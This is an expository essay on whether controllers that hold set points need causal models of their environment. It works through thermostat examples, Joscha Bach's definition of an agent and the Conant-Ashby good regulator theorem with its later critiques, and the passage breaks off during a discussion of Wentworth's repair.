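# Agents as controllers: whether keeping to set points requires a causal model of the environment

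## Controllers, set points and causal models

A controller, or regulator, is a system that measures a variable and acts to keep it near a chosen value, called the set point. Examples include thermostats, cruise control in cars, and the mechanisms that hold the human body's core temperature close to 37 °C. Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with designing such systems. Cybernetics, which took shape alongside it in the 1940s, applied the same scheme to animals, people and machines. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how several sciences use the word "agent", and gives control theory's minimum requirements as a set point and feedback that opposes departures from it. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach adds one requirement, defining an agent as a controller combined with something that generates its set points. That definition often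 comes with the stronger claim that such a controller can keep departures small over time only if it learns what its own actions cause.

### The feedback loop

The engineering textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of a house that has a gas furnace and a thermostat on the living-room wall. The controlled variable is the room's temperature, which a sensor inside the thermostat measures. The furnace is the actuator, the part that can change the temperature. The plant is the part of the world under control, here the house and its furnace. The set point is the temperature at which the thermostat holds the room, say 18 °C, and the deviation is the current temperature minus the set point. Heat leaking out to the cold air is a disturbance, as is a gust of wind or an open door. The set-point generator is whatever produces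 or changes the set point, such as a hand on the dial or a timer. Some newer thermostats contain a motion detector and learn from a household's comings and goings what the set point should be through the day.

In the chapter's example, the air outside stays at 50 °F (10 °C), and at 6 a.m. the thermostat's setting rises from 55 °F to 65 °F (about 18 °C). The room is now well below the set point, so the thermostat opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the temperature rises until it is slightly above the set point, and the valve closes. The room then cools slowly because the walls are well insulated, and the furnace lights again when the temperature is a little below the set point. This is feedback because the action depends on the measured deviation, and it is negative feedback because the action opposes that deviation. The loop regulates the thermostat's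 reading, and it regulates the house's temperature only to the extent that the reading tracks it. If the thermostat is near a lit fireplace, it can read 65 °F while the study is cold.

Feedforward control responds to the disturbance instead. With a second sensor outdoors, a furnace can burn harder when the outside temperature drops, before the living room has cooled. *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, a set of lecture slides on industrial process control, compares the two methods. Feedback corrects for any kind of disturbance and needs no mathematical model of the process, but it does nothing until a deviation exists. Feedforward can in principle prevent the deviation, but it requires at least a crude model of how the controlled variable responds to the disturbance and to the actuator.

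An inaccurate model can make a feedforward controller miss its set point. Suppose the house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. Holding it at 18 °C when it is 10 °C outside then takes enough heat to sustain a difference of 8 degrees. If the designer underestimates the rate of heat loss by a tenth, the furnace delivers a tenth too little heat, the difference settles at 7.2 degrees, and the house stays at 17.2 °C. A pure feedforward system cannot detect this error, so engineers normally add feedback to correct it.

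Feedback can keep a system close to its set point even when the controller has little information about its environment. In the textbook chapter's example, a 1 per cent gradient slows a car with a fixed throttle by 5 mph, and feeding the speed error back to the throttle cuts that effect by a factor of 101. This simple form of feedback still leaves the car about 0.6 mph short of a 65 mph set point, even on a flat road. Integral action, which adds up past errors and acts on the total, removes the shortfall.

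### Counting deviations over a horizon

"Keeping deviations small" needs a measure. Let x(1), x(2) and so on be the room's temperature one step from now, two steps from now, and onwards, and let r be the set point. The horizon H is the number of steps that count. The cost is the sum of the squared deviations:

J(H) = [x(1) − r]² + [x(2) − r]² + … + [x(H) − r]²

Squaring the error makes a room that is too warm as bad as one that is too cold by the same amount, and makes one error of 2 degrees as bad as four errors of 1 degree. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard engineering version, the linear quadratic regulator, which adds a penalty for control effort (fuel, for the house) and takes the expected value of the total because disturbances are partly random.

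With H = 1, this cost yields the ordinary thermostat. Let a step last one minute. In that minute the house loses ℓ degrees, and the furnace, if lit, adds b. If the deviation now is e (negative when the room is too cold), the next deviation will be e − ℓ with the furnace off and e − ℓ + b with it on. Comparing the two squares, lighting the furnace is the cheaper choice exactly when

e < ℓ − b/2

The best policy, or rule for choosing actions from observations, is therefore a switch with a threshold. For a house that loses 0.05 degrees a minute and a furnace that adds 0.2, the threshold should be 0.05 degrees below the set point, at 17.95 °C. If there is a fixed penalty c each time the furnace turns on or off, the best policy has two thresholds, c/b apart, and a real thermostat cycles within the narrow band between them. A thermostat can do this without any algebra, using a strip of two metals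 that bends as it warms and opens a contact. Jean-Simon Bonnemain patented a temperature regulator built around a bimetallic rod in 1783, according to the control-theory textbook chapter *Historical Introduction*.

A longer horizon changes little while the set point is constant and heat arrives at once, but it matters when the set point changes to 18 °C at 6 a.m. Suppose the controller has the timetable and a one-hour horizon. At 5:30 the sum already includes the deviations from 18 °C that will follow the change, so starting the heating early lowers the total even though it makes the room too warm for its night setting at 5:45. A one-step controller never increases the current deviation to reduce later ones. Choosing the right time to start requires information about how fast the room warms up, whether an engineer supplied it or the controller found a good starting time by trial and error.

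### Seeing an action and setting it

That information is about causes, which are easy to confuse with regularities. A causal model represents which values tend to occur together and also what would happen if something outside the system set a variable to a given value.

In a simplified example, a room starts half the hours of the winter at 16 °C and half at 20 °C. It keeps its temperature for the hour if the furnace is off and ends the hour 2 degrees warmer if the furnace is on. A thermostat set to 18 °C runs the furnace only in the cold hours, so a log of the winter shows that hours with the furnace on end at 18 °C and hours with it off end at 20 °C. Anyone who sees the furnace running should therefore expect a cooler room. Suppose someone then disconnects the thermostat and tosses a coin each hour to decide whether to run the furnace. Hours with the furnace on now end at 18 or 22 °C, averaging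 20, and hours with it off end at 16 or 20 °C, averaging 18. Turning the furnace on therefore warms the room by 2 degrees, even though a running furnace goes with a room 2 degrees cooler when the thermostat controls it.

The notation for the difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(next temperature | on) is the probability of a temperature given that the furnace was seen to be on. P(next temperature | do(on)) is its probability given that an intervention turned the furnace on. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model, which determines both probabilities. It consists of external variables, determined by factors outside the model (the weather); internal variables, determined within it (the furnace's state, the next temperature); a function that gives each internal variable from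 its causes; and a probability distribution over the external variables. The intervention do(on) replaces the function for the furnace's state with the constant "on" and leaves the function for the temperature unchanged.

Recording the starting temperature helps because, among hours that begin equally warm, observing the furnace's state and setting it lead to the same prediction of the room's temperature, provided nothing else influences both the furnace and the room. But the thermostat's log contains no hour that began at 16 °C with the furnace off, so we can't compare the furnace being on and off at that starting temperature. Even a full winter of a controller's records can therefore be insufficient to determine the effects of its actions without further assumptions.

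*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets out Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Association, P(y | x), concerns what one observation implies about another, such as how warm a room will probably be in an hour given that the furnace is running. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns the effect of an action, such as how warm the room will be in an hour if someone forces the furnace on regardless of the temperature reading. Counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′), concern what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the furnace stayed off last night and the room fell to 12 °C, how cold would it have been had the furnace run? The notation means the probability that y would have followed x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

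Answers to higher-level questions settle lower-level ones, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for nearly every structural causal model, no amount of data from one level can settle every question at the levels above it. Even experiments leave the counterfactual question open, because nobody can run the same night twice.

### Four ways to have a model

The lecture slides say that feedback needs no mathematical model of the process. *Historical Introduction* says that all controller design implies a model, whether or not anyone writes it down. These claims are compatible, because an engineer can install a thermostat without writing an equation for the house but has still assumed that opening the gas valve warms the room. If the engineer wires the contact backwards, the furnace will run when the room is hot and stay off when it is cold. It is harder to say whether the controller itself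 has a model, and people have meant at least four things by that.

One sense of "model" is structural. A controller models the plant in this sense if its states change as a simplified version of the plant's states would. For example, a thermostat would model a house if it contained a small insulated box that warmed and cooled in step with the house. Roger Conant and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used "model" this way in a 1970 paper on regulators. A thermostat's bimetallic strip on its own is at best a weak example of such a model.

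Engineers more often use "model" to mean an explicit forward model, a component that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. A thermostat with a small computer could use one to compare furnace schedules for the next hour, carry out the first minute of the best schedule, and then repeat the calculation with a new temperature reading. Zhu describes this method as model predictive control, and contrasts model-based learning with model-free learning, which improves a policy or its value estimates directly from experience without building a predictor. A forward model can be causally wrong. For example, one fitted to the winter's log without the starting temperatures would predict that lighting the furnace leads to a cooler room.

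A controller's behaviour can also contain information about the plant when no component makes predictions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) say that an agent's policy contains a world model if the policy alone determines, to within a bounded error, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, however the agent works inside. In a linear quadratic regulator, the information is in the gain, the number by which the controller multiplies the deviation. An engineer calculates the gain from the plant's equations and then installs only the gain. For the thermostat, anyone who knows the one-step cost can work out from the switching point of 17.95 °C that ℓ − b/2 equals −0.05, but cannot work out ℓ and b separately. A loss of 0.05 with a furnace adding 0.2 fits, and so does a loss of 0.15 with a furnace adding 0.4.

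Finally, the model may belong to an observer's description of the controller. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask whether an observer can assign to each internal state of a controller a belief about its environment, so that the beliefs change consistently as sensor readings come in. A belief here is a set of possible conditions of the environment. "Furnace on" might stand for "the room is cold". Their test of success is looser than a sum of squares. For example, a thermostat might count as good if, from a suitable start, it keeps the room between 19 and 25 °C indefinitely. When an observer can assign such beliefs, they say the controller "has" a model, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator "is" one. They accept that the model may be trivial and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same device.

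### Purpose as error correction

The idea that pursuing a goal amounts to correcting an error came out of wartime gunnery. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to an anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried and failed to build. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they generalised the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which calls behaviour teleological when the remaining distance from a goal controls it through negative feedback. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its motion has no final condition to reach. The paper then divides feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. A cat predicts when it runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. The paper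 also holds that purpose, so defined, is "quite independent of causality". Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) presents the house thermostat as a feedback chain with no human link in it, and describes the body's internal regulation as an assembly of thermostats and similar controls. It also describes a driver on an icy road who gives the wheel small, quick turns to find out how the car responds, which in Pearl's terms is an intervention made to gain information. Ashby came to the subject from medicine, and wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to find the principles for restoring normal function to a sick organism.

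The 1943 scheme thus allows goal-seeking without prediction and defines purpose without reference to causality. Those who think of agents as controllers that must learn the effects of their actions hold that purpose is no longer independent of causality once deviations count over a long enough period. Under what conditions does keeping to set points require a causal model of the environment, and in which of the four senses must the controller have it?

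## Joscha Bach's definition of an agent

Joscha Bach, founder of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, has explained his definition of an agent mostly in interviews, and the wording varies. In episode 212 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Joscha Bach* (2021), he describes an agent as "a controller with a set point generator". In Clearer Thinking's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), he says that a controller becomes an agent once it has a model of the future, because it can then work out that the future branches depending on what it does and that some branches are preferable. Rutt's *EP 334 Worldviews* (2026) records a shorter version, in which an agent is a controller that models the future.

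A thermostat with a timer has a simple set-point generator, so it arguably meets the 2021 wording, but it doesn't meet the later ones because it has no model of the future. If having a model is part of what "agent" means, then agents have models by definition, and no theorem is needed to show it. The claim that needs an argument is that a controller that keeps its deviations small for long enough ends up with a model, and so becomes an agent.

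### Improving a thermostat

Bach usually explains the idea by describing improvements to a thermostat. His fullest version is an answer about free will, apparently from a conversation with the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, *Donald Hoffman Λ Joscha Bach on Consciousness, Free Will, and Gödel* (2022). A transcript of the answer appears in *Joscha on Self*, a collection of Bach's remarks compiled by others. He lists the improvements all at once and gives no figures, so the order and numbers below are only illustrations.

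The simplest thermostat decides whether to switch the heating on from its present measurement and a single parameter, such as the switching point of 17.95 °C worked out earlier. A well-chosen value makes the regulation more efficient, but the device still acts only on the deviation in the next moment, and Bach says it has no model.

Now suppose the sensor is too close to the heater, which makes it 3 degrees warmer than the room. A thermostat set to 18 °C will then switch the heater off when the room has only reached 15 °C. An engineer with a second thermometer could measure this error and build in a correction that subtracts 3 degrees from the reading while the heater is running. The thermostat would still only react to its present measurement.

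An open window is harder to deal with because the thermostat has no sensor for it and can detect it only through its effect on how fast the temperature changes. The house in the earlier example loses 0.05 degrees a minute and has a furnace that adds 0.2, so the temperature should rise by 0.15 degrees a minute with the furnace on. If it rises by only 0.05, something is removing an extra 0.1 degrees a minute, and an open window is a likely cause. A single reading of 17 °C looks the same whether the window is open or shut, so the controller needs a memory of past readings and of its own switching. In Bach's example the window is right above the sensor, so the cold air may be reaching the sensor but hardly affecting the room, in which case extra heating would be a mistake.

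Bach's list also includes the weather, the times of day when people open the door, and the ageing of the sensor. Feedback hides the ageing. If the sensor comes to read 1 degree too high, the thermostat will keep the reading at 18 °C while the room stays at 17 °C, and the log of readings will show no error. The fault does change how much fuel the house burns. When it is 10 °C outside, holding a room at 17 °C takes an eighth less heat than holding it at 18 °C, if heat loss is proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. But to detect the fault this way, a controller needs a record of how much fuel the house burned in similar weather when the sensor was new, and some reason to think that the insulation hasn't been improved since.

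If the room gets too hot, someone may open the window, so the effect of running the furnace depends on how the residents respond. A table of average window openings by the hour wouldn't capture this. Bach concludes that at some point the controller has to represent people as controllers too, with their own set points. He tells Clearer Thinking that agents are harder to model than most patterns because an agent can change its internal state, and predicting it takes something more like a program than a fixed template.

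This thought experiment makes a good case that each addition could improve the regulation, but it doesn't show by how much. Later additions presumably help less. Correcting a 3-degree sensor error makes a difference every day, while a theory of the residents' window habits might save very little fuel.

### What Bach means by a model

In the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), Bach defines a model as a set of variances and invariances. The variances are parameters that can each change within a permitted range. The invariances are computable relationships that constrain the parameters' values with respect to each other. For the thermostat, the variances might be the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the states of the furnace and the window. One invariance would be the equation that gives the indoor temperature a minute from now, which is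 an explicit forward model in the terms used earlier.

Bach judges such a model by whether it makes the next incoming values predictable, but a model can pass this test and still be wrong about causes. The model fitted to the winter's log without the starting temperatures would predict every hour perfectly for as long as the thermostat controlled the furnace, even though it has the furnace's effect backwards.

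A different part of Bach's account rules this out. His controller compares the trajectories that would result from its own decisions, such as turning the furnace on now or leaving it off. This requires knowing the effects of interventions, which the log doesn't supply. Bach makes a related point on Clearer Thinking, where he says that many of the patterns machine-learning systems find are just correlations, whereas people go on from patterns to the systems that produce them. His host, Spencer Greenberg, recalls flipping a switch just as a bell happened to ring and instantly feeling that he had caused it. Bach agrees that timing is crucial to discovering causes. But the anecdote also shows that timing can mislead, since Greenberg could have settled the matter by flipping the switch a few more times.

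Bach tells Rutt that causality is ultimately a property of models, and he tells the Future of Life Institute that it depends on a mind dividing the universe into separate things. He adds that this division isn't arbitrary, because the mind bases it on what stands out and what compresses well. On this view, learning what one's actions cause would include finding a way to divide up the environment that makes their consequences predictable.

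### The controller in its own model

The thermostat itself is the last thing added to its model. Suppose the model predicts that the room will reach 21 °C by noon, the controller turns the furnace down in response, and the room stays at 18 °C. The prediction was wrong because the controller acted on it. To forecast the temperature correctly, the model has to include a system whose behaviour depends on the model's own contents. Bach says that a sufficiently capable controller will discover such an agent in its world, and he calls the resulting representation a self-model.

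Bach says the controller makes this discovery before it understands how its own modelling works. It therefore has to guess at its future decisions as it guesses at the weather, and it improves by learning the limits of its modelling. He distinguishes the self-model from the agent it represents. The "I" is part of what the system represents, and the whole system does the controlling. He treats consciousness separately, telling Rutt that it consists in perceiving one's own act of perception and that a first-person self may or may not accompany it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026* gives a similar summary of a talk that accompanies an essay of the same name by Bach and Hikari Sorenson. His definition of an agent mentions only control and modelling, so it leaves open whether an agent is conscious.

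In the 2021 interview, Bach also tells Lex Fridman that "agent" names a class of models people use to interpret parts of the universe, and that an agent is not necessarily a thing in the universe. This seems to conflict with the account above. In one of his examples, Angela Merkel is acting as chancellor, and we can treat either her or Germany as the agent, depending on how we frame what is going on. In another, a parent who doesn't understand their child will see someone pursuing set points as well as possible, perhaps confusedly, and of their own free will. A parent who can predict each choice, and can arrange things so that the child makes it, sees something automatic, and Bach says that it no longer makes sense to attribute free will to the child.

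This seems to conflict with the claim about learning, because whether a thermostat has come to store facts about its house should not depend on how well a visitor understands thermostats. One way to reconcile the two is to say that observers choose which systems to describe as agents, but the description is accurate only if the system actually uses a model to regulate. The word "model" then refers both to the controller's forward model of the house and to the observer's model of the controller.

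### Getting colder in order to get warmer

Bach thinks a controller needs a model when it minimises the deviation over a longer span than the next moment. To do this, he says on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "you need to model what is going to happen". He gives the example of a person whose set point is to be comfortable in life, but who may have to become uncomfortable first.

The same thing can happen with heating. Suppose a pellet stove is so full of ash that it keeps a room 2 degrees below the set point. Its controller can run a cleaning cycle, which puts the fire out for a while. If it does nothing, the deviations over the next three hours will be 2, 2 and 2 degrees. If it cleans the stove, they will be 3, 0 and 0. Squaring the deviations and adding them up gives these costs:

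| Horizon | Do nothing | Clean the stove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 9 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 9 |
| 3 hours | 12 | 9 |

A controller should leave the stove alone if it counts one or two hours and clean it if it counts three. Doing nothing gives a total squared deviation of 4H over a horizon of H hours, while cleaning gives 9 over any horizon, so cleaning is better once H exceeds 2¼. With plain deviations, cleaning would already be better at two hours, when the totals are 4 for doing nothing and 3 for cleaning, so how long a "long" horizon has to be depends partly on how one measures deviation.

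Bach thinks a longer horizon is probably better. In a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode 392), he asks what the longest game is that someone could be playing, and describes cancer as playing a shorter game than the organism it grows in.

### The argument in steps

Put together, Bach's remarks suggest the following argument.

1. The controller's cost counts deviations over many steps, and not only the next one.
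2. Its actions affect later deviations, and an action that makes the next deviation larger can make later ones smaller.
3. The better the controller predicts those later effects, the lower it can keep its cost.
4. It has enough sensors, memory and computing power to learn to predict them.
5. Therefore, a controller that keeps its cost low comes to hold a causal model of its environment, including the effects of its own actions.

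The fourth premise reflects conditions that Bach states himself. He says that if the task is complex enough, and the controller has enough capacity and sensor feedback, then its task is to model the entire universe it is in, along with itself. He doesn't claim this when these conditions aren't met, so an ordinary thermostat isn't a counterexample.

Bach is more cautious in his written work. In an essay on goals for the Foundational Questions Institute, he asks how a physical system can have goals at all, as opposed to attractor states, the conditions into which a system settles as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. He looks for the least one has to say about a system to describe it as choosing and pursuing a goal. A reader on the institute's forum asked why four components from the essay (functions for encoding, prediction, preference and decision) should develop so often in nature.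 Bach replied that a system with the resources for adaptive regulation, and with sufficiently general information processing, will "on average outperform all similar systems" if it develops a model that allows for goal-directed action. Such an advantage would explain why evolution tends to produce systems that model, but some systems could still regulate well without a model.

Premises 1 to 4 support the cautious version, and the stove example illustrates the limits of that support. Suppose the room is cold half the time because of ash and half the time because of damp pellets, which cleaning doesn't fix. With damp pellets, cleaning gives deviations of 3, 2 and 2, whose squares add up to a penalty of 17. Over three hours, a controller that can't distinguish the two cases has a penalty of 12 if it never cleans and an average of 13 if it always does. A controller that can distinguish them cleans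 only when there is ash, and its average penalty is 10.5. Knowing the cause therefore reduces the average penalty by 1.5 compared with never cleaning. If acquiring and using that knowledge adds more than 1.5 in the same units, the controller does better without it.

Better prediction doesn't lower the cost, either, unless it changes what the controller does. Over ten hours, doing nothing costs 40, while cleaning costs 9 if the problem is ash and 45 if it is damp pellets. A controller that has to act on its best guess should therefore clean whenever the probability of ash is above about 14 per cent. Improving its estimate from 50 to 90 per cent changes neither the action nor the result. The third premise is true as a statement about what is possible ("can keep its cost"), but a controller may gain nothing from much greater accuracy.

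Concluding in line 5 that a causal model is necessary, and not just helpful, requires another premise, that only a causal model would bring the cost low enough. Suppose we require the stove's average cost over three hours to stay below 11. A controller can meet that standard only if it responds differently to ash and damp pellets, but it doesn't have to predict anything. A device that follows the rule "clean when the ash pan is full" has an average cost of 10.5, the same as one that simulates the next three hours under each action. An engineer could have written the rule, or a model-free learner could have learned it by trying both actions many times. The rule carries some information about what cleaning does, so it might count as a model in Richens and colleagues' sense. But unlike Bach's controller, it doesn't represent several futures and choose among them.

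The missing premise is more plausible when circumstances vary so much that nobody could write a suitable rule for each of them, and Bach's condition that the task be complex enough seems intended to cover this. His description of driving suggests that the condition is hard to meet. He tells Rutt that when he is tired, he sees two blobs of light instead of a car in front of him. If the blobs move apart, the car is getting closer and he brakes; if they move together, he can speed up a little. This leaves him capacity to think about philosophy. He also says that he knows the blobs are tail lights, and that he thinks one must build a deep and coherent model of the world before ignoring most of it. So the example is consistent with a model being necessary for learning to drive, though a driver uses much less of it from moment to moment.

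Another reader on the forum thought Bach's essay was about the good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby's attempt to prove that the best regulators must be models of what they regulate.

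## The good regulator theorem

Bach's argument needs the premise that a controller can perform well enough only if it has a model, and a theorem by Conant and Ashby seems to supply it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they wanted to show that making a model is necessary for regulation, not just helpful. They expected that an engineer designing a regulator for airport traffic could then start by modelling the traffic without worrying that the work would be wasted. They also expected that neurophysiologists would know in advance that the brain has to model its environment, because the brain is a regulator for its owner's survival.

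Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite the theorem as proof that good control requires an internal model. The psychologist Martin Seligman and three colleagues cited it this way in 2013, using "model" to mean a representation that lets the brain simulate possible futures, which is close to what Bach means. The theorem's original paper proves something much weaker. A 2021 repair gets closer, but it needs extra conditions.

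### States, actions and outcomes

The theorem concerns three variables: the state S of the system being regulated, the regulator's action R, and the outcome Z, which S and R jointly determine. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S is the state of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. The wind and the bird's angle of approach are disturbances that affect S.

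A smaller example is easier to calculate with. Suppose a system has three equally likely states and the regulator has three possible actions, a, b and c. The outcome is 0, 1 or 2:

| State | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Conant and Ashby consider three ways to measure success. One is to ask whether the outcome always falls within a chosen set of good outcomes. Another is the root-mean-square of the outcomes on a numerical scale, which resembles the sum of squared deviations used earlier. The one they adopt is the entropy of Z:

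H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, in bits. It is 0 if the same outcome always occurs, 1 bit for a fair coin, and about 1.585 bits for three equally likely outcomes. It works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

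In the table, a regulator that always uses b gets each of the three outcomes a third of the time, so the entropy is 1.585 bits. Always using a gives outcome 0 a third of the time and outcome 1 otherwise, so the entropy is 0.918 bits. Always using c also leaves 0.918 bits, and no constant action does better. But a regulator that uses a in state 1 and c in states 2 and 3 gets outcome 0 every time, so the entropy is 0 bits.

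### The law of requisite variety

Ashby had already worked on how much a regulator can achieve with a limited range of responses. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he argued that the amount of information a certain channel can carry limits how much regulation is possible. This became known as the law of requisite variety, whose slogan is "only variety can destroy variety".

The law is easiest to derive when each action would lead to a different outcome in every state. Anyone who knew the action and the outcome could then work out the state, so R and Z together must carry at least as much information as S. This gives

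H(Z) ≥ H(S) − H(R)

For example, if there are eight equally likely states (3 bits) and the regulator has only two actions (at most 1 bit), the outcome will have at least 2 bits of entropy, however the regulator chooses its actions.

The table above breaks the condition, because action c gives 0 in both state 2 and state 3. The best rule uses a a third of the time and c two thirds of the time, so H(R) is 0.918 bits. The inequality would imply that at least 0.667 bits remain, when in fact none do. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version that allows for this:

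V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, of the regulator's responses and of the effects that remain. K stands for buffering, the variety that the system absorbs without the regulator's help, as insulation does for a house. In the table, action c makes the difference between states 2 and 3 irrelevant. That difference amounts to 1 bit and arises two thirds of the time, so K is 0.667 bits and the lower limit on V(E) falls to 0.

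Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. The derivation supports the first point, because the law follows by arithmetic once its condition holds. Whether a real plant meets that condition is a separate question. As an example of a missed option, a designer who forgot about K might add a second heater to a house that only needed insulation.

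A regulator also needs very little knowledge to satisfy the law. Principia Cybernetica gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. The law limits what a regulator can achieve with a given range of responses, but it doesn't imply that the regulator predicts anything.

### The proof

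The 1970 theorem is about how the regulator's action depends on the state. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator by the probabilities P(R | S), the chance that it takes each action in each state, so a regulator may act at random. A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower H(Z).

They first prove that if an optimal regulator uses two different actions in the same state, both lead to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator for the table uses c in states 2 and 3, but tosses a coin between a and b in state 1. The outcome is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.650 bits. Choosing a more often in state 1 moves probability from the less common outcome to the more common one. Making two probabilities more unequal while keeping their total the same always lowers the entropy, and here it reaches 0 when the regulator stops using b in state 1. If the two outcomes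 had been equally likely, a shift in either direction would have lowered the entropy. A regulator that randomises between actions with different outcomes in the same state can therefore always be improved, so it isn't optimal.

An optimal regulator can still randomise between actions that have the same outcome. In state 2, both b and c give 0, so tossing a coin between them does no harm. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. They remove it by choosing one of the tied actions and always using it, which leaves the outcomes unchanged. The simplest optimal regulator then has exactly one action for each state, so there is a function h such that

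R = h(S)

In the theorem, the regulator is a "model" of the system only in the sense that its actions are a function h of the system's states.

The proof assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The table violates this assumption, because using b in state 1 and a in states 2 and 3 gives 1 every time, which also has an entropy of 0. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) gives a proof without this assumption.

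### The gap between the title and the proof

The mathematician John Baez tried to make sense of the paper for a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*, and got stuck. He complained that the paper uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly states the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion, so he wrote down his own guess at the theorem's core. His confusion is understandable, because the title, abstract and theorem differ. The title refers to every good regulator, but the abstract refers to those that are as successful and as simple as possible. It also calls them isomorphic with the system, which usually implies a one-to-one correspondence, while the theorem provides only a function from states to actions.

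"Every" is wrong because a regulator that tosses a coin between b and c in state 2 is just as successful as one that doesn't. Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments on the theorem, but say the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. This assumes that a regulator is simpler without randomness, but as Thobani points out, it may take more work to build a regulator with no noise than one with some.

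"Isomorphic" is also wrong. Under the rule that uses a in state 1 and c in states 2 and 3, someone who knows only that the regulator used c can't tell whether the system is in state 2 or 3. This isn't a serious flaw in itself, since a model can leave out detail, as a map of an underground railway leaves out most of the city. But a rule that uses a, b and c in states 1, 2 and 3 also gives 0 every time, and it keeps all three states distinct. Neither rule involves randomness, so they count as equally simple, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the one that carries more information.

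A regulator can even meet the definition while carrying no information. If one entry in the table is changed so that action c gives 0 in state 1 too, a regulator that always uses c is optimal. Its action is a function of the state only in the sense that a constant is a function of anything. Thobani gives the example of a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, but it doesn't model the position of the hole. The 2025 theorem for embodied agents also allows trivial models, but it is not a claim that the brain must work in a particular way.

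Entropy is also a strange measure of success for a controller with a set point. Suppose the set point in the table is 0. The rule that always gives 1 never reaches it, yet its outcomes have an entropy of 0, the same as those of a rule that always gives 0. A regulator that gives 0 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so by this measure it is worse than the rule that always misses. Yet its mean squared deviation from the set point is only 0.1, compared with 1 for that rule.

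Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that the location of the range could be chosen freely. This is reasonable for a thermostat with a dial, but it isn't true of every system. In the table, no regulator can hold the outcome at 2, because no action gives 2 in state 2.

Replacing entropy with the expected squared deviation from the set point brings the set point back in, but it makes the theorem almost too obvious to need a proof. In each state, the best regulator takes the action that leads to the smallest deviation, so if it breaks ties consistently, its action is a function of the state. The forum post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls even the original version "correct but trivial".

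### A regulator that already knows the state

The most serious problem with using the theorem to support Bach is that its regulator never has to infer the system's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, notes that the original paper introduces a problem in which the regulator must act on some information about the disturbances, but solves one in which it has perfect information about S, because the proof describes the regulator by P(R | S). A device that copied its input to its output would count as a model of the system.

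The 1970 theorem doesn't cover cases where a regulator must infer a disturbance from its effects, as when a thermostat has to infer an open window from the room's slow warming. A model seems most useful in such cases.

Conant and Ashby distinguish error-controlled regulation (feedback) from cause-controlled regulation (feedforward) by where the regulator gets its information. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. An error-controlled regulator can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to 0, because it can act only after errors have occurred. Conant and Ashby consider this type primitive and concentrate on cause-controlled regulation, although they add that much of what they say applies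 to both.

A commenter on Harwood's post argues that a room thermostat keeps the temperature at whatever value the user sets without modelling or learning anything, and that it falls outside the theorem. The theorem's set-up does not include time, the outcome does not affect the system's state, and the regulator receives no information about the outcome. Harwood replies that one can imagine the same process repeating at each time step with no memory of the last. But he accepts that the theorem concerns what the best behaviour is, not how a regulator might learn it by trying out actions. Bach's claim is partly about learning, so the theorem could support it only indirectly.

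### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth starts by giving the regulator an input X instead of the state S, and at first assumes that X contains enough information to determine S. For the thermostat whose sensor reads 3 degrees too warm while the heater is on, a reading of 21 °C with the heater on and a reading of 18 °C with it off both mean that the room is at 18 °C. If only the room's temperature affects the outcome, a regulator that avoids needless variation will respond to both inputs the same way. It behaves as if it had corrected the reading, but it may only be looking up each combination in a list.

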